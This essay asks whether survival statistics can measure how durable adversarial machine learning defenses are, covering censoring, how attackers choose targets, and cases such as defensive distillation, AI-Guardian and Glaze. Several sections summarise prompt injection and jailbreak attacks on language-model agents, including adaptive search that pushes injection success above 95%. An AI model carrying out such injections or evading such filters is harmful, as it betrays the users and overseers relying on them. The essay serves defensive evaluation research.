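# Does a long-unbroken machine learning defense show strength or neglect? Censoring and attacker attention in survival statistics

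## What it means for a defense to survive

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning models fail, and how to stop them. Researchers publish defenses, which are methods meant to keep a model behaving correctly while someone tries to make it fail. Other researchers publish attacks on those defenses, and many defenses are broken quickly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most are. Others have remained unbroken for years. Engineers use survival analysis, a branch of statistics, to study how long machine parts last. Researchers could use it to ask how long a defense usually lasts and whether one that has lasted a long time deserves more trust. To do so, they would need a clear definition of what it means for a defense to survive, which is harder to give than one might expect.

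### Two defenses and how they broke

An attacker can alter some pixels in an image of a handwritten 7 so that a person still sees a 7 but a neural network that reads digits answers 0. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. In November 2015, Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and three colleagues proposed a remedy called defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. A first network learns from labeled digits and then assigns probabilities to each training image, giving a sloppy 7 perhaps 80% for "7" and 20% for "1". A second network, the one put into use, learns from those probabilities instead of the labels. The researchers hoped this training would make the network harder to fool. On one network, it cut the success rate of an existing attack from about 95% to less than 0.5%.

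A claim like that needs limits, because nobody can protect a digit reader from an attacker who may repaint the whole image. The threat model states what an attacker may know and do, and the claim covers only attacks within those limits. For distillation, the attacker could study the trained network and change up to 112 pixels, about one in seven, before the tampering counted as detectable. Carlini and colleagues, including Papernot, want attackers held strictly to such limits. If researchers claim a defense is safe under one measure of change and an attacker succeeds under another, Carlini and colleagues consider the result worth publishing, but it "is not a break of the defense".

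In July 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Their attack made distilled networks give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing on 96.4% of images, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average, well inside the limit. The same attack worked 86% of the time on an undefended network, though they grant that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Their result was a break, meaning a public demonstration that a defense fails within its own threat model.

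Carlini and Wagner's attack was also adaptive, meaning it was designed against a particular defense by someone who knew how that defense worked. They first looked at why the older attack had failed, and found that distillation inflated the network's internal scores so much that the attack could no longer identify useful changes to the input. The adversarial examples still existed, and a slightly modified version of the attack found them.

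The same terms apply to chatbots, though less precisely. If an assistant can read and reply to its user's e-mail, an attacker can send that user a message containing an instruction and hope that the assistant obeys it. This is called a prompt injection. Spotlighting, a defense from 2024, uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from the rest, so that the model keeps to its user's task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) first tested it against a fixed set of known injections, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time. They then used a search program that repeatedly revised its injections based on the results, and the success rate rose above 95%. Human contestants in a red-teaming competition (an organized attempt to make a system fail) produced 265 successful attacks on the same defense.

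The attacker here does not control the user's own instructions but may put any text in the message, so there is no equivalent of the 112 pixels, and it is harder to say when an attack has gone outside the threat model.

Both defenses did well against existing attacks and badly against attacks designed to break them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes the same pattern in systems that look up documents before they answer.

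### When the clock starts and stops

The survival time of a defense is the time from its publication to its break. Both ends of that interval need a decision.

Publication could mean the preprint (the version authors post online, often before any review), acceptance by a conference, or the release of working code. Attackers can start work on the day of the preprint. Acceptance means reviewers have vouched for the method. A code release makes an attack much easier, because without it the attacker has to rebuild the defense first, as Carlini and Wagner did with distillation.

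The distillation preprint dates from November 2015. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on 22–26 May 2016, and the first attack paper followed on 14 July. The defense therefore lasted eight months if counted from the preprint, or seven weeks if counted from the conference.

The end date is also uncertain, because the July paper was only the first of several results against the defense. In August, a second paper by Carlini and Wagner, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images under three different measures of change. Someone who wants a decisive break might use August as the end date.

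In November, a revised version of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could evade distillation by seeing only the network's answers. Someone who cares about remotely hosted systems might prefer that date. In May 2017, two of the defense's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), wrote in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that the defense "can now be evaded". A historian could reasonably choose the date of that concession.

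| Clock stops at | Counted from the preprint | Counted from the conference |
|---|---|---|
| First attack paper, July 2016 | 8 months | 7 weeks |
| Stronger attacks, August 2016 | 9 months | about 3 months |
| Attack without access to internals, November 2016 | 12 months | about 5 months |
| Inventors' concession, May 2017 | 18 months | about 12 months |

These figures all describe one defense, and the largest is about eleven times the smallest.

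Papernot and McDaniel also proposed a repaired version of distillation in 2017, which could count as the old defense surviving or as a new defense with its own start date. The same problem arises in a more recent case. On 6 May 2024, Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, described an image defense that a top security conference had accepted. Changing one line of the defense's evaluation code reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Its developers added a new component, but another one-line change broke that version too. In late May they supplied a third version, which Carlini also broke. This history could be recorded as one defense or three. Measuring survival from the conference gives a negative time, because the first break appeared two weeks before the conference opened.

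The least bad convention is probably to count from the first preprint to the first public break, and to enter a repaired version as a new defense. Outsiders can first read how the method works when the preprint appears, and starting there rarely produces nonsense like a negative lifetime. Using one convention consistently matters more than which one is used. If half the entries in a table start at the preprint and half at the conference, some of the differences in their lifetimes will come from the choice of start date.

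Survival statistics also depend on what counts as a break, because defenses often fail by degrees. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine learning conference and got past six completely and one partially. Among those seven, accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to 55%. Chatbot defenses also fail to different degrees. Nasr and colleagues beat three commonly used filters for prompt injections more than 90% of the time, but a fourth, PIGuard, only 71% of the time.

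Survival analysis in its simplest form requires a date on which the defense stopped working, so someone has to decide what failure rate counts as broken. Few people would call a filter that fails 71% of the time intact, but they might disagree about one that fails 20% of the time, and the answer ought to depend on what its developers had promised. A stricter or looser threshold changes the date, and could change it by years for a defense that decays in stages under a series of improving attacks.

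### Lifetimes that have not ended

Suppose a household installs ten new light bulbs and checks them a year later. Four have burned out, after 3, 5, 8 and 10 months, and six still work. How long does a bulb last?

Averaging the lifetimes of the four dead bulbs gives 6.5 months, which is too low because it leaves out the six that were still working. Counting those six as if they had died on the day of the check gives 9.8 months, which is also too low because they lasted longer than that. We know only that each of their lifetimes exceeds twelve months. Statisticians call such a lifetime right-censored, meaning that observation ended before the event occurred, so the true value lies somewhere to the right of the last observation on a timeline.

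An unbroken defense is like a bulb that still works. If its preprint came out in December 2023 and nobody had published a break by December 2026, its survival time is at least three years, and may turn out to be three years and a week or thirty years. Leaving such defenses out of the data makes defenses in general look weaker than they are. Censoring of this kind is routine, and statisticians have long had good tools for it, but those tools require that the bulbs were switched on, which for defenses means that people were trying to break them.

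### Attacked and held, or never attacked

Suppose two of the six working bulbs are in a cellar that nobody enters, so they are never switched on. They still work after a year, but that is no evidence of how well the factory made them. On the household's list, they look the same as the bulb over the kitchen table, which has been lit every evening since January.

Published defenses include both sorts. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it, was attacked and held. The method trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. It was one of nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined. They were competent outsiders who knew how it worked, and they could not invalidate the claims made for it. The network still classified 47% of images correctly under their attack. The attacker won more than half the time, but a break has to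 contradict the original claims, and this result did not.

A defense has the status "never attacked" if no competent outsider has ever tried to break it. It might be excellent, or changing one line of code might be enough to break it, as it was for the defense Carlini broke in 2024. There may be many defenses that have never been attacked.

The definition specifies an outsider because nearly every defense paper includes tests by its own authors, and counting those would leave almost no defenses in the never-attacked group. Distillation shows why such tests shouldn't count for much. In July 2016, the same month the defense was broken, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it cut the success rate of a second existing attack from 88% to under 1.5%. The measurement was sound for that attack, but the attack took no account of distillation,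 and a reader who classified the defense as "attacked and held" on that evidence would have been wrong immediately.

It is also not enough for authors to try adaptive attacks on their own defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defenses whose authors had done so. Those authors were not necessarily careless or dishonest, since people who have spent a year building a defense are badly placed to break it.

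Even a defense that outsiders have attacked without success may be insecure, because no number of failed attacks can rule out one that works. Nasr and colleagues write that an empirical test can at most fail to prove that the defense is broken. Still, a serious failed attempt is evidence, and its weight depends on who tried, how hard, and with what knowledge of the method. A defense that nobody has tried to break lacks this evidence.

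At any moment, a defense has been broken, has been attacked and held, or has never been attacked. A table of publication dates and break dates can show only whether a defense has been broken. Two defenses might both have a preprint from December 2023 and a blank in the break column, even though several research groups spent months attacking the first and gave up, while nobody downloaded the code for the second. A statistician who receives only the table would treat both as right-censored at three years and credit them with equal endurance, although only the first has withstood attacks.

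## How many published defenses have been attacked, and which attacks leave a record

Nobody seems to have counted how many published defenses outsiders have tried to break, and even counting the defenses is hard. For defenses of image classifiers, the best figures are a by-product of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the results) could break defenses without human help. The test required finding as many defenses with working code as possible.

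### From 612,495 papers to 46

They started with almost every paper posted over ten years to arXiv, where machine learning researchers usually put their preprints, and narrowed the collection in four steps.

| Papers left | How the researchers got there |
|---|---|
| 612,495 | Collected ten years of arXiv papers |
| Just over 10,000 | Ran a simple classifier to find papers on adversarial machine learning |
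| 1,652 | Had the language model GPT-4o pick out papers that might propose a defense against adversarial examples |
| 211 | Dropped papers with no link to code, then checked the rest by hand and kept those that were certainly defenses and differed from one another |
| 46 | Tried to run the code |

The 1,652 papers are the nearest thing to a count of published image defenses, but the count is rough. The researchers accepted a fairly high rate of false positives to avoid missing any defenses, so some of the papers don't propose one. The search also could not find defenses that were never posted to arXiv.

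The figure of 211 undercounts published defenses because it excludes those without public code. The hand check also removed near-duplicates. Adversarial training alone has dozens of variants that differ in how the network learns but not in how someone would attack it, so an attack on one would very probably work on the others. Whether to count them as one defense or dozens depends on the purpose of the count. A survival table that gave each variant its own row would appear to contain much more evidence than it does, because the variants tend to break or hold together.

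### Why thirty in 1,652 is not a break rate

In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues say that later work has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. Dividing thirty by 1,652, 211 or 46 does not give a break rate. The results are less than 2%, 14% and 65% respectively, and the first would make image defenses look extremely durable.

The figure of thirty is too low. The footnote cites five papers, three of which covered ten, thirteen and nine defenses, while the other two covered one each. It leaves out defensive distillation and the seven defenses that Athalye and colleagues got past. These omissions are not a fault, because the footnote is meant to show that even experts find defenses hard to evaluate.

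Other breaks are never published as papers. Researchers do not usually consider breaking a single defense enough for a paper, as Carlini and colleagues note, so attack papers tend to identify a weakness that many defenses share. Someone who breaks one defense might tell nobody, or might post a note about it, as Carlini did in 2024.

The count of 1,652 includes false positives, near-duplicates, and papers that have not passed peer review, whereas the thirty are all peer-reviewed.

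Cleaning up both numbers still would not produce a break rate, because that also requires knowing how many defenses competent outsiders attacked, and no step of the filtering provides that count. If attackers had tried forty defenses and broken thirty, three quarters of the defenses they tested would have failed, but the broken share of all 1,652 published defenses would still be under 2%. That share would be the same if attackers had tried all 1,652 and broken only thirty.

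Some researchers would object to the thirty for a different reason. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the field holds defenses to a nearly perfect standard, because attackers in these tests get direct, unlimited access to a model isolated from its surrounding system. A real attacker would also have to get past passwords and monitoring. This is a reasonable complaint about how much a break matters in practice, but it does not reduce the number of breaks, as long as the defense was claimed to withstand an attacker with that access. Their paper also indicates how few defenses are easy to test: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, IBM's open-source library for evaluating model security, lists 31 defenses against altered inputs.

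### The longer list

For years Carlini kept a public list of every paper on adversarial examples. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) said it had more than 1,000 entries. It had 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, a notice from the research group at Waseda University in Japan that has continued the list. The group had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, bringing the total to about 16,500.

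These lists are less useful as a denominator than their size suggests. The Waseda group trained a classifier on the original entries and adds any new paper that the classifier scores at 40% or higher. The August 2026 entries include a certified defense for robots, a design for clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors, and a web firewall paper that scored 73%. The page doesn't separate attacks from defenses or match them with each other.

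*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 review articles on AI security and privacy. After excluding those that were neither attacks nor defenses, it counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers. If the long list had the same mix, it would contain over 7,000 defenses. That is surely too many, because the list also includes the kinds of papers Zhang excluded. An estimate of "a few thousand at most" is probably as precise as anyone can give.

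Most defenses could still be unattacked even though attack papers outnumber defense papers. Zhang counts a paper as an attack if it mainly demonstrates or evaluates a way to exploit a vulnerability, and the target is often not a defense. Researchers can publish by trying a known technique on something new, and each newly released language model gives them another target.

### Defenses whose code no longer runs

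Carlini and colleagues excluded 165 of the 211 distinct defenses with public code at the last step because they could not get them to work after a few hours of effort on each. Usually the code needed outdated versions of other software, or came without instructions for installing it or training the model. They stress that they are not accusing these papers of errors.

Code that doesn't work protects a defense because an attacker first has to rebuild the method from its description, which can take longer than the attack. If the attack then succeeds, the inventors can reply that the attacker rebuilt the method incorrectly. Carlini and colleagues concede that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings in their own benchmark, and they ask readers not to treat a successful attack there as a definitive break.

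So a defense can become harder to attack as it ages, for reasons unrelated to its strength. Its recorded survival time keeps growing even after no computer can easily run it. Sixteen of the benchmark's defenses use the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library that has since changed a great deal, and no agent broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version. They ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer models have long overtaken, so those sixteen defenses may have less protection now.

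Other defenses never had public code. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defenses against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training and sets off with a trigger. About 80% of the papers provided code. Abad and colleagues considered only defenses with public code that ran for their own experiments. Most testers would make the same sensible choice, so the same defenses get tested repeatedly while the rest stay unbroken for years without anyone testing them.

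A defense for a language model can become untestable even if its code still works, because the model it protects can change. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers that use language models in security research or study the security of those models. More than a fifth did not identify the exact model version used. A name like ChatGPT can refer to several versions, and companies update them regularly. In one of their experiments, the version affected how well a model resisted jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker who breaks a defense two years later may therefore have attacked a different system from the one its inventors tested.

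### Who has tested the language model defenses

Language model defenses are newer, and reviewers have started to count them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, searched for prompt injection research up to 20 October 2025 and found 41 defense papers and 37 attack papers. They tested eight defenses on a new set of tasks in which an agent has to act on what it reads. Comparisons of jailbreak defenses are about as small. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three, which cover seven, nine and nine defenses.

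A comparison that runs the same attacks against every defense is an outside test but not an adaptive one. In 14 of the 37 attack papers, a program searches for wording that works, but Wang and colleagues found that researchers still judge defenses mainly against hand-written injections. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language model defenses worse than the testing of image defenses was a decade ago. When a defense's inventors use a search program, they usually take an existing one without adjusting it to the defense.

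A few outside groups have run adaptive tests. Zhan and co-authors bypassed eight published defenses in 2025, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve, and *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten, some of which offered protection. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The total is 31 if no two groups tested the same defense, but it is probably lower because testers are likely to pick well-known defenses.

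The counts of 31 and 41 are not directly comparable. The 41 papers concern only prompt injection and stop in October 2025, while the 31 include jailbreak defenses, ready-made filters and tests from 2026, by which time more defenses had come out. Even so, a published prompt injection defense is probably more likely to face a serious outside attacker than an image defense is, because there are fewer prompt injection defenses and companies have agents to protect.

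Attackers' attention is uneven. Several recent defenses leave the language model unchanged and add a separate program that checks each action the agent tries to take, such as sending an e-mail, against fixed rules. Narisetty and colleagues compare seven such systems and point out that the systems' inventors report results mostly from fixed sets of attacks. Some have gone further. Progent's inventors, for example, built adaptive attacks against part of their own design. But nobody has run a standard, independent, adaptive test on the whole group.

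Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of 183 backdoor defenses "consider an adaptive attacker", with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). But they also write in the same paper that researchers almost never test these defenses against attackers who know how the defenses work. Both statements can be true only if papers that consider an adaptive attacker often don't build a proper attack. The inventors ran these tests themselves, so a defense that passed one could still belong in the never-attacked group.

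### Failed attacks

Researchers who try to break a defense and give up have no break to report, so they seldom write a paper. Nobody can count these unpublished failures directly, but a neighboring field shows signs of the same habit. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined papers that use machine learning to solve equations such as those of fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad results, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. It is hard to believe that no project in the field had failed. Outlets for negative results exist, but they are small compared with the rest of the literature. *Position* (2024), an essay in favor of publishing such results, mentions a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" at one of the largest machine learning conferences.

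Unreported failures usually make new methods look better than they are, but in attack research a failure means the defense held, so leaving it out makes the defense look less tested than it is. Some defenses that appear never to have been attacked have been attacked and held, but nobody can tell how many.

Failed attacks do get published when they accompany successful ones. In a paper about defenses they had broken, Athalye and colleagues also reported that adversarial training had held. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly tested nine configurations of defenses against an attacking program that learned from its failures. Only one held, a filter in ordinary code that checked the model's answers before a user saw them. It had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, a result that would have made a much less interesting paper on its own.

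The Progent test is a rare published case of a failed attack on a single defense. Narisetty and colleagues planted instructions in the material an agent was reading. The instructions worked 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. A hand-written adaptive attack did no better, working 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that they used one small model and one pattern of attack, and that they did not try the stronger method of having a program optimize the wording. On this evidence, the right entry for Progent is "attacked and held", with a note on how hard the attackers tried.

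### Breaks that nobody discloses

Successful attacks can also go unrecorded. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) lists as a limitation that published attacks may be a biased sample, because sophisticated attackers may never disclose their successes. A criminal who can get past a company's filter has good reason to keep quiet, since publicity would lead the company to fix the filter. Zhang notes that little of what companies do to protect their models enters the public record. A company that broke its own defense in an internal test could also repair it without telling anyone.

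Only public breaks are counted, so a defense that someone has secretly beaten still counts as unbroken. Its recorded survival time runs until someone publicly reports a break, and can therefore greatly overstate how long the defense was safe to use.

How common secret breaks are probably depends on whether anyone uses the defense. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the thirteen defenses they broke. An attacker gains nothing by secretly breaking an unused defense, so for most academic defenses, unpublished failed attacks are likely to be a more common gap in the record than secret breaks. Secret breaks are a much more serious possibility for the filters on widely used chatbots.

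Researchers who intend to publish an attack also keep it private for a while. Tramèr and colleagues told the inventors of all thirteen defenses about the breaks before releasing their paper, and the inventors of twelve replied and confirmed the results. This custom slightly delays the record of a break, which hardly matters for lifetimes of several years, and it makes the record more reliable.

### Where failed attacks are visible

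A few public sources can include failed attacks. The website robust-ml lists adversarial-example defenses that have public code. Each entry gives the threat model, the accuracy the inventors claim, and any third-party analyses, which anyone can submit. That is most of what a survival table would need, and the site could also record defenses that held, since an analysis need not end in a break. But it lists only 14 defenses from conferences and workshops, none later than 2019, plus four preprints in a separate table. A missing analysis would mean only that nobody had submitted one with public code.

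The agents' attempts from AutoAdvExBench are also public. On Nicholas Carlini's website, visitors to *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* can select the defenses that no agent broke and open a log for each attempt. Few other public sources show how an attack failed.

Many of these failures are very little evidence about the defense. Before an agent could attack, it had to get the defended model to accept an image and return an answer in a standard form. The agent that did best on real research code managed this for 31 of 51 implementations. It never got as far as attacking the other 20, so those failures show only that the code was awkward to work with. The attempts also cost little, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense depending on the model.

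The logs include a defense that had already been at least partly broken. It plants deliberate weaknesses in a network as honeypots, so that the defender can recognize attacks that use them. The agents that produced a result left its accuracy unchanged at 37.7%, and the benchmark lists it as not successfully attacked. But Carlini had published a partial break of the honeypot defense in 2020, which is one of the thirty-odd in the footnote. Someone who relied on the logs alone would have recorded the defense as "attacked and held" about five years after that break.

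Leaderboards have a similar weakness. RobustBench, for example, ranks image defenses by their accuracy under a standard set of automated attacks. Each high score records failed attacks, but nobody designed those attacks for that particular defense.

Contests between people and defenses give better evidence, because people can adapt. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public prompt injection challenge, released its labeled submissions and the outputs of every defense, so anyone can examine the failed attempts. The success rates still depended partly on who took part. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, a group of over 500 participants succeeded in every scenario. A fixed set of known attacks had succeeded in none of them.

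A weak attacker's failure to break a defense is little evidence that the defense is strong. Most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, so nearly all of those earlier attacks had failed.

Suppose that of 100 defenses, 50 are sound and 50 have a serious flaw. A weak attacker tries all of them and breaks 5 of the flawed ones. Of the 95 that remain, 50 are sound, or 53%, barely more than the original 50%. A skilled attacker who breaks 45 of the flawed ones leaves 55, of which 50 are sound, or 91%. A table that records only "attacked and held" would have the same entry for a defense that survived either attacker.

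## How attackers choose their targets

Nobody assigns defenses to attackers. Researchers pick their own targets, and several have explained their choices in print.

### What attackers look for

Tramèr and colleagues could not evaluate every recent defense, so they chose thirteen using two criteria. First, each defense had to come from a paper accepted at one of three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS). They took acceptance as a sign that independent reviewers found the defense interesting and sound. Second, each defense had to illustrate some concept clearly. If two defenses used the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they chose only one. In a blog post about the project, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) described the thirteen more loosely as defenses "that looked interesting". Nasr and colleagues chose twelve "well-known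 defenses" for language models, aiming to cover a wide range of techniques.

A defense that exists only as a preprint has little chance of meeting such criteria. Carlini wrote in the 2020 post that many preprints propose defenses with obvious flaws and never get into a conference, which he called natural and no cause for worry. Experts have to prioritize, but passing over these preprints can skew survival statistics. An expert may read a preprint, see at once why the defense would fail, and move on without writing anything down. The defense then stays unbroken in the data because its flaw was too obvious to be worth demonstrating.

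An obvious flaw attracts attackers if a leading conference has missed it. Carlini (2023) broke AI-Guardian, an image defense, in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*. Hundreds of defenses appear every year, and Carlini chose this one because a top security conference had accepted it and "it was obviously insecure".

Carlini could tell from the claims in the AI-Guardian paper that the defense was weaker than reported. Its inventors reported that an attacker who could replace the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, nearly every digit lies entirely inside that area, so the attacker could replace a 7 with a 0. The defense that Carlini broke in 2024 was similarly reported to have over 60% accuracy against an attacker who may shift every pixel by up to half the distance from black to white. Carlini pointed out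 that this attacker can turn every image into the same gray square. A network that has to tell ten digits apart can't be right more than about 10% of the time when every image is identical.

Working code also makes a defense a more likely target. The code for all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked was public or available on request, though they did not list working code as a criterion.

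### Why one break is seldom enough for a paper

Breaking an image defense typically takes a few hours and no new technical ideas, according to Carlini's AI-Guardian paper. That doesn't mean attackers have tried nearly every defense, because an easy break teaches readers little and is therefore hard to publish. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Carlini recorded a two-and-a-half-hour attack keystroke by keystroke, using code that the defense's inventors had supplied. He concedes in the paper that when a standard method is enough, the break offers few general lessons beyond the failure of one particular idea. He also said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* that the people who know how easy these breaks are won't write papers about them.

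A defense's inventors have even less reason to publish a break of it. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, and Carlini wrote in a 2020 post that reviewers don't accept those.

Some attackers get around the problem by breaking many defenses in one paper. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten defenses that try to recognize adversarial examples. This let them draw two general conclusions that one broken detector would not have supported: researchers were not testing such defenses thoroughly, and adversarial examples are much harder to detect than people had thought.

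Attacking defenses in batches distorts their survival times. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from about two years of research and published their attacks in February 2020. In a table based on that paper, all thirteen lifetimes end in the same month, so the oldest defenses appear to have lasted longest only because they were published first.

Attackers can also break a defense as a way to study some other question. Carlini's paper on breaking AI-Guardian is largely about whether GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, could work as a research assistant. Carlini gave the instructions and GPT-4 wrote all the attack code, which reduced the defense's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. Much stronger models exist now, and they may make attacks easy enough that researchers will test unremarkable defenses even when they don't expect to publish the results.

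Language model defenses have taken more work to attack. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), a position paper, describes attacks on language models as increasingly ad hoc and human-driven, because attackers can write almost anything and programs have trouble searching so many possibilities. Nasr and colleagues noted that testing with many people is expensive. An attacker who expects to spend weeks rather than an afternoon on a defense has more reason to choose a famous one.

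In the 2024 post, Carlini estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people could break the image defenses that top conferences accept, and was amazed that dozens of them weren't racing to do it. Carlini therefore promised that anyone who breaks such a defense and sends in the attack before Carlini has published one will get a free dinner at the next conference they both attend.

The offer covers only four security conferences: IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS. It excludes machine learning conferences because they accept too many defenses, as well as defenses in other areas, such as malware detection and watermarking. Carlini would still like to hear about breaks that fall outside the terms, but even though he was willing to pay for attacks, he limited the reward to a small and prestigious part of the literature.

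Carlini reported in that post having broken over 30 published defenses, often with co-authors, which is about as many as the AutoAdvExBench footnote counts for the whole field. The record of breaks therefore depends heavily on what one person and a few collaborators found interesting and had time for. If Carlini had changed subjects in 2018, many image defenses would probably have longer survival times today without working any better.

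### Glaze, a target because people used it

Someone with a few pictures by an artist can train an image generator to imitate that artist's style. Glaze is a free tool that makes small changes to artwork before the artist posts it online, to disrupt this training. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, surveyed artists and found that over 93% believed it protected their style and over 88% wanted to use it.

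Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, attacked Glaze and two similar defenses, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They described these as popular protections, with over a million downloads and coverage in the *New York Times* and on CNN. Their attacks mostly combined ordinary image-processing tools, so the paper would have contributed little if nobody used the defenses. But artists were relying on them, and some might have posted work that they would otherwise have kept offline.

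Glaze's code was not public and its inventors were unable to share it, so Hönig and colleagues tested the released Windows program from the outside. Attackers would probably not have gone to that trouble if Glaze had been an obscure academic defense instead of a popular tool.

The researchers asked people to compare pictures from a generator trained on protected art with pictures from one trained on unprotected art. If people preferred the pictures from the first generator half the time, the protection had no effect. With the best single method for getting around the protection, the median preference rate was above 40% for each of the three tools. Even when nobody tried to get around Glaze, the rate was 30% with a standard training program, whereas its inventors' evaluation, which used a different program, implied at most 10%.

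The Glaze team thanked the attackers and confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version and some effect on the second. They released version 2.1 with extra protection, but argued that people are better off with imperfect protection, as they are with virus scanners and spam filters. They also found that the attack often damaged the image, especially faces and textured art. Hönig and colleagues in effect reject the comparison with virus scanners, which can be updated, because an artist cannot recall a picture that somebody has already downloaded.

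The Glaze paper appeared in February 2023 and the attack by Hönig and colleagues in June 2024, which gives a survival time of sixteen months. Yet the tools behind the best attacks already existed when Glaze came out, and they believe that even low-skilled forgers could have bypassed it from the start. If they are right, the sixteen months measure how long it took somebody to publish a careful test. Another group had published an attack called IMPRESS by December 2023, although Glaze's inventors disputed its evaluation. Glaze therefore received two outside attacks in less than a year and a half, which is probably more than most published defenses ever receive.

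### Which way the bias runs

Some of attackers' reasons for choosing a target may be linked to how strong the defense is. If so, the attacked defenses are an unrepresentative sample, and the share that broke is a biased estimate for the rest. This distortion, called attention bias, can make the ignored defenses look either better or worse than they are.

If attackers prefer prominent defenses, and prominent defenses are better than average, then the defenses nobody has attacked are weaker on average than those attackers have tested. A long unbroken record for an unattacked defense would then be worth even less than the results for the tested ones suggest. Prominent defenses may be better because conference reviewers, though they make many mistakes, presumably reject more bad defenses than good ones, as Carlini's remark about obviously flawed preprints suggests.

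If attackers prefer defenses that look breakable, as Carlini did with AI-Guardian, the defenses they attack will break more often than defenses in general would. The ones they ignore may therefore be stronger than that break rate suggests.

Conference acceptance could also push in this second direction. In a 2020 post, Carlini complains that the only way to get a defense accepted seems to be to claim that it works under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Reviewers turn down good papers that make narrower claims, and such claims also give attackers less to contradict. A careful defense of this kind could be sound but remain a preprint and never attract an attacker.

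Choosing one defense per idea has a more predictable effect. Tramèr and colleagues left out defenses that they expected to fail in the same way as one they had chosen. The omitted defenses are probably about as weak as the chosen ones, although nobody has published a break for them. Tramèr and colleagues didn't predict these similarities perfectly, and later found that some of the thirteen defenses they chose also failed in similar ways.

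The first kind of bias has a limit. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they targeted, so the defenses they ignored could not have had a higher failure rate. When attackers break nearly everything they try, the defenses they ignore can have a much lower failure rate but only a slightly higher one. Those defenses could still be worse in another way, by failing more completely or taking less effort to break.

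Retractions of scientific papers raise the same problem. *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community* (2012), by Jeffrey Furman, Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray, compared retracted biomedical papers with a matched group of other papers. It found that retractions were most frequent among highly cited papers and concluded that attention is a key predictor of retraction. The obvious explanation is that more readers find more errors. Another is that startling results can attract more citations and may also be wrong more often than dull ones. Citations and retractions would then be correlated even if readers checked every paper equally carefully.

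### Sixty-nine cryptosystems

Cryptography offers a better test, because there is a complete list of candidates and a date on which an official body singled some out. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST posted 69 submissions to a competition for post-quantum cryptosystems, which are methods of encrypting or signing data that should withstand quantum computers. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) tracked what happened to the submissions and counted one as broken if somebody had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128, the widely used cipher NIST had set as the minimum security level.

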